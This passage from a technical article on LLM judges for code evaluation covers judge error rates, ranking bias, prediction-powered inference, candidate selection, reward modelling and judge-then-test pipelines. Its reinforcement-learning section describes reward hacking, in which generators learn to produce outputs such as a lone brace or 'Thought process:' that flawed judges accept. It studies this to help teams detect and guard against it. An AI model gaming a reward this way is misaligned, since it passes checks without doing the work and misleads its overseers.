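With one attempt per problem, the judge scored the base model 16 points higher than the judge-trained one. With 128 attempts, the judge's gap shrank to less than a point, while the tests still showed a 16-point gap. The tests understate all three models' performance because the MBPP prompts omit function names, but that doesn't explain why the judge's gap shrank.

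Nobody knows what damaged the trained models. It may have been a fault in how they were saved or loaded, and the version trained on test results was damaged almost as much, so the damage is not evidence that judge rewards corrupt a model. It is still a good reason to publish the share of valid programs next to any judge-based score. A parser can measure that share without tests, and none of the 70,239 invalid answers passed the tests.

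### Ranking models

If a judge has the same error rates for two generators, their false positive rates cancel when you subtract one score from the other:

$$q_A - q_B = (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,(p_A - p_B)$$

For the GPT-4-turbo rates, a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 2.2. The order is still right, so a ranking needs no correction, but detecting the smaller gap takes about 20 times as many candidates.

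The judge can rank two generators in the wrong order if its error rates differ between them. Suppose generator A passes 50 percent of its tasks and generator B passes 40 percent, but B's mistakes are slightly more plausible, so the judge accepts 55 percent of them, compared with 50 percent of A's. The judge then accepts 61.0 percent of A's candidates and 61.8 percent of B's. Applying the same correction to both scores puts A at 50.0 percent and B at 53.6 percent, which widens B's false lead from 0.8 points to 3.6.

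*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this happening with real models, on exam questions instead of code. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but it scored 12.7 points lower than Qwen when Mistral Large was the judge. Correcting the scores with shared error rates widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points, with a 95 percent interval from 19 to 49. The warning sign was the difference between the judge's true and false positive rates, which was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's.

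Fiedler recommends reporting this difference for each model, with a confidence interval, before relying on any corrected comparison. A reliable comparison requires similar values across models, but similar values don't guarantee one. On mathematics questions, the two models were nearly tied and the judge's values for them were not clearly different, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

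The judges in CodeJudgeBench were much more accurate on programs from some code generators than on programs from others, so a team can't rely on a judge's error rates from last year's generator when ranking this year's.

### Combining a few tests with many verdicts

A safer method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the test results and uses the judge only to refine them. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as combining a small labelled sample with predictions on a large unlabelled one.

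The team runs tests on a random sample of a generator's candidates and has the judge read both the sample and everything else. The estimate, in a refined version called PPI++, is

$$\hat{p} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(q_{\text{rest}} - q_{\text{sample}})$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the share of the sample that passes its tests, and $q_{\text{sample}}$ and $q_{\text{rest}}$ are the shares that the judge accepts in the sample and among the other candidates. If the judge accepts more of the sample than of the rest, the sample was probably a little too easy, and the formula lowers the estimate. For example, suppose 40 percent of 200 tested candidates pass, and a judge with DeepSeek's rates accepts 38 percent of the sample but only 35 percent of the other 10,000. With $\lambda$ = 0.79, the estimate is 0.40 − 0.79 × 0.03, or 37.6 percent.

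The weight $\lambda$ determines how far to trust the judge. When the untested group is very large, the best value is approximately

$$\lambda = (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}$$

This approaches zero as the judge gets worse, which leaves the test results unadjusted. A bad judge therefore does little harm here, but it makes the error very large in the earlier correction.

How much the verdicts add to the tests depends on the correlation $r$ between verdicts and test labels. When the untested group is large, the variance of the estimate is $1 - r^2$ times what the tests alone would give. At a pass rate of 40 percent, GPT-4-turbo's rates imply a correlation of 0.22, so 200 tests combined with its verdicts are about as precise as 210 tests alone. DeepSeek's rates imply a correlation of 0.77, so the same 200 tests are about as precise as 490, and the margin of error falls from 7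 points to 4. At that correlation, the margin on the gap between two generators with 200 tests each falls from about 10 points to 6, which is enough to detect a true difference of 10 points with some confidence.

Each generator needs its own tested sample, because tests on one generator's code don't show how accurate the judge is on another's. In Fiedler's biology example, the judge was close to useless on Gemma's answers. PPI++ with a separate sample for each model still correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

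*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) tested the method for ranking models, again with exam questions. With labels for 5 percent of the answers, the estimated rankings had correlations of 0.77 and 0.79 with the true rankings on two of the benchmarks. This is useful for separating strong models from weak ones, but not for ordering models with similar ranks.

The tested sample has to be random. If a team tests only the candidates the judge rated as doubtful, the judge will look worse than it is, and the ordinary formula will give the wrong answer. Extensions of the method allow a team to choose candidates as results come in, but they require a record of each candidate's probability of being chosen.

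### Choosing among candidates

A judge's tendency to be too strict or too generous matters less when selecting among candidates, because only the order of the candidates counts. Having more wrong candidates raises the chance that one of them ranks first.

Jiang and colleagues tested this in CodeJudgeBench with five solutions per problem. The judge compared a correct solution with each of the wrong ones and succeeded only if it preferred the correct one every time. The table gives the success rate for solutions from two generators.

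| Judge | Solutions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.9% | 42.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 73.7% | 37.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.5% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 65.2% | 37.2% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 61.1% | 29.9% |

These scores are lower than the same judges' scores on single pairs because the judge has to get every comparison right. If a judge prefers the correct program with probability $a$ in each comparison, and the errors are independent, it beats $w$ wrong programs with probability $a^w$. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on about 70 percent of the pairs it had written itself, which would give 49 percent against two wrong programs and 24 percent against four. Its score of 42.5 percent is plausible for a mix of problems with one to four wrong solutions.

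A judge's understanding of a problem can affect every comparison it makes on that problem, so its errors are not independent and the fall is less steep than the formula suggests. Position bias makes the fall steeper, because a judge that favours the second program will fail as soon as the correct one comes first in a close comparison. Jiang and colleagues think this is why AceReason did worse than Qwen3-14B here, although the two were almost equal on single pairs.

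The test is stricter than most practical uses, where any correct program will do. To estimate the benefit in practice, suppose one of five candidates is correct and a yes-or-no judge reads each separately. You pick at random among those it accepts, or among all five if it accepts none. Without a judge, a random pick would be correct 20 percent of the time. This rises to 28 percent with GPT-4-turbo's rates on Java and to 76 percent with DeepSeek's rates on contest programs. When most candidates are wrong, a low false positive rate matters more for selection than a high true positive rate, because the judge has more chances to accept a wrong program than to reject a correct one.

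### Rewarding a model in training

In reinforcement learning, a judge's score can replace test results as the reward. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the rewards of a group of programs for the same problem, using the advantage formula given earlier for training judges. If the judge accepts or rejects at random with fixed error rates, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantage of a correct program over a wrong one is

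$$\frac{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}{\sigma}$$

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use this to model how the share $w$ of wrong programs changes during training:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. As long as the true positive rate is higher than the false positive rate, wrong programs become rarer. Noise slows learning without changing where it ends. If the false positive rate is higher, the generator gets worse. Rad and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on Python tasks with artificial errors in the reward, and its accuracy rose or fell as the model predicts.

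The artificial errors were random, but a judge's errors have patterns that a generator can learn. GPT-4-turbo may therefore be unusable as a reward, even though its difference of 0.22 would be enough if its errors were random. Suppose 5 percent of wrong programs share a feature, and the judge accepts 90 percent of these and 48 percent of the other wrong programs. The overall false positive rate is still 0.50, but programs with the feature get a higher average reward than correct programs, of which the judge accepts 72 percent. Training therefore makes them more common. As they replace other wrong programs, the false positive rate climbs towards 0.90 and the difference falls from 0.22 towards −0.18, even though the judge hasn't changed.

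A generator can only exploit a judge's flaw if it produces output that triggers it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied judges of mathematics answers that sometimes accept nonsense, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". They multiplied how often the model produced each pattern by how often the judge accepted it. The pattern with the highest product took over first in all 12 of the main training runs where the model learned to exploit the judge. The pattern that the judge accepted most often took over first in only six of them.

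Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a false acceptance is often the only reward in its group, so it has a large effect. The researchers had to plant the patterns in the model's earlier training data because the model almost never produced them otherwise. Control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps. Generators write plausible bugs all the time, however. In the example above, 3 percent of all programs have the favoured feature. In a training step with 256 programs, those with the feature would earn about seven false rewards from the start.

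The evidence for code shows that judges differ greatly in how well they work as training rewards. Zhu and colleagues trained two Qwen models on the same 24,000 contest problems with different rewards. The table gives the share of problems solved, averaged over four benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0% | 31.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, a general judge | 29.3% | 35.1% |
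| AceCodeRM-7B | 33.2% | 38.2% |
| Executed tests | 37.0% | 39.1% |
| CodeScaler | 38.6% | 43.4% |

Zhu and colleagues attribute CodeScaler's lead over tests to its finer scores, which distinguish between programs that all pass or all fail the tests. But CodeScaler had already learned from test results on the same problems, so its lead hardly shows that training doesn't need tests.

CodeScaler also had safeguards. It accepted code only from a single block, parsed it, and gave invalid programs a reward of zero and every valid program a positive reward. Adding these safeguards to Skywork's judge raised the smaller model's result from 29.3 to 32.0 percent. CodeScaler's remaining lead of 6.6 points over that version therefore comes from better judgment.

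When Zhu and colleagues added 20,000 problems without tests, the result of training with CodeScaler improved slightly, to 39.6 percent. With AceCodeRM, the generator got steadily worse during training. With Skywork, training collapsed, as answers became extremely long and rewards dropped quickly. You would expect rewards to rise if the generator had found a way to fool the judge, so the collapse looks more like instability than exploitation. There is less direct evidence that code generators learn to exploit a judge's false positives than the theory might suggest.

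Selection tests won't show which judges are safe to train with, as the repository study by Shum and colleagues showed. The agent trained with their poorly calibrated judge solved 15.0 percent of the tasks in Terminal Bench, which tests work at a command line. The agent trained with a better calibrated judge solved 31.3 percent, and the one trained on tests solved 30.0 percent.

Executed tests have false positives too. In the training runs described in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that a static check of the tests could have flagged in advance. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) observes that researchers often treat rewards from executed tests as exact.

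A team that uses a judge's scores as the reward for training a generator should therefore keep running tests on a random sample of the programs the judge accepts. If the share that fails rises during training while the judge's scores keep improving, the generator is learning to write incorrect programs that the judge accepts. When most problems have tests, *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* advises giving the judge's reward only to programs that pass them.

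### Letting the judge abstain

If a judge can flag the cases it is likely to get wrong, a team can run tests or ask a person about those cases and accept the judge's verdict on the rest. The share of cases the judge decides and its accuracy on those cases show how well this works.

*When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?* (Aly, Assaf and Kobti, 2026) tries this with a system called MARCH on pairs of programs from CodeJudgeBench. For each program, one agent gives an opinion, another turns the opinion into a list of claims, and a third checks the claims without seeing the original reasoning. The program with more claims that pass the check wins. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B served as all three agents.

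The system failed because it often used the same questions for both programs, so the answers could not distinguish them. It returned a tie in 78 to 95 percent of comparisons, depending on the setting. Aly and colleagues added a rule that withholds the verdict whenever the questions are identical. The rule requires no labels or further model calls.

| Problems | Same model asked directly | MARCH, all pairs | Pairs kept by the rule | MARCH, kept pairs |
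|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 94.3% | 28.7% | 62.5% | 43.5% |
| Medium | 75.0% | 21.2% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| Hard | 45.1% | 13.5% | 37.9% | 28.9% |
| All | 73.4% | 20.7% | 50.6% | 36.9% |

The abstention rule does find pairs that MARCH usually gets wrong. The published figures imply that it was right on only about 4 percent of the pairs it withheld. But even on the pairs it kept, it did worse than a coin toss, because ties count as errors. The same model asked directly was right twice as often and answered every pair. Abstaining only helps if the judge is useful on the remaining pairs, so a team should first compare any elaborate system with the same model asked a single direct question.

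The obvious signs of doubt in an ordinary judge are unreliable, whether the sign is a middling score, a verdict that changes on a second reading, or a choice that changes when the two programs are shown in the opposite order. DeepSeek's confident errors in the contest study and the results of Campos and colleagues showed this. The cut-off for treating a verdict as doubtful has to be set using tested programs of the kind the judge will see.

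### Judge first, then test

When tests are available but slow, these pieces fit into a sequence:

1. Parse every candidate and reject those with invalid syntax.
2. Have a cheap judge score the rest.
3. Accept candidates above a high cut-off and reject those below a low one.
4. Run the tests on everything in between.
5. Run them on a random sample of the confident verdicts as well.

The last step catches confident errors and keeps estimates of the judge's error rates up to date. It also allows an unbiased estimate of the pass rate, provided that each sampled candidate is weighted to account for the untested ones it represents. If there are no tests, the doubtful cases can go to a stronger reasoning model or a person, but someone still has to determine whether each candidate in the random sample is correct.

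Whether this saves anything depends on how long judging takes. If a judgment costs $c_J$, a test run costs $c_T$, a share $e$ of the candidates is doubtful and a share $a$ of the others goes into the random sample, the cost per candidate is

$$c_J + \big(e + a(1-e)\big)\,c_T$$

If 30 percent of candidates are doubtful and the team samples 5 percent of the rest, about a third of all candidates go through the tests. The table shows three cases with these proportions. Zhu and colleagues measured the times for CodeScaler and for contest tests, the 78 seconds is DeepSeek's time in the contest study, and the ten-minute test suite is an assumption.

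| Judge and tests | One judgment | One test run | Average with the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScaler, contest tests | 0.04 s | 0.14 s | 0.09 s |
| Reasoning model, contest tests | 78 s | 0.14 s | 78 s |
| Reasoning model, ten-minute test suite | 78 s | 600 s | 279 s |

Using a reasoning model to filter code before testing makes no sense if the tests finish in a fraction of a second. When the tests are slow, filtering can halve the time, though the model may also take longer to judge a change to a large project than a contest program.

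Writing tests can take more time than running them. CodeScaler was ten times as fast as a system that writes its own tests, but writing them took about two thirds of that system's time. If good tests already exist, most of the speed advantage disappears.

The same is true in training, where generating the programs usually takes the most time. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) replaced tests with static checks for one generator, which cut the time per training sample from 29.3 to 26.5 seconds. A judge that took more than 2.8 seconds per program would have made that training slower than it was with tests.

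The formula can also calculate costs in money if prices replace seconds. Most of a reasoning judge's cost comes from the text it writes, so a team should measure the average length of the judge's answers on real candidates and multiply it by the provider's current price. For repository work, judging can cost less than using generated tests, as it did for Raghavendra and colleagues, but their figures leave out the cost of testing candidates to measure how often the judge is wrong.
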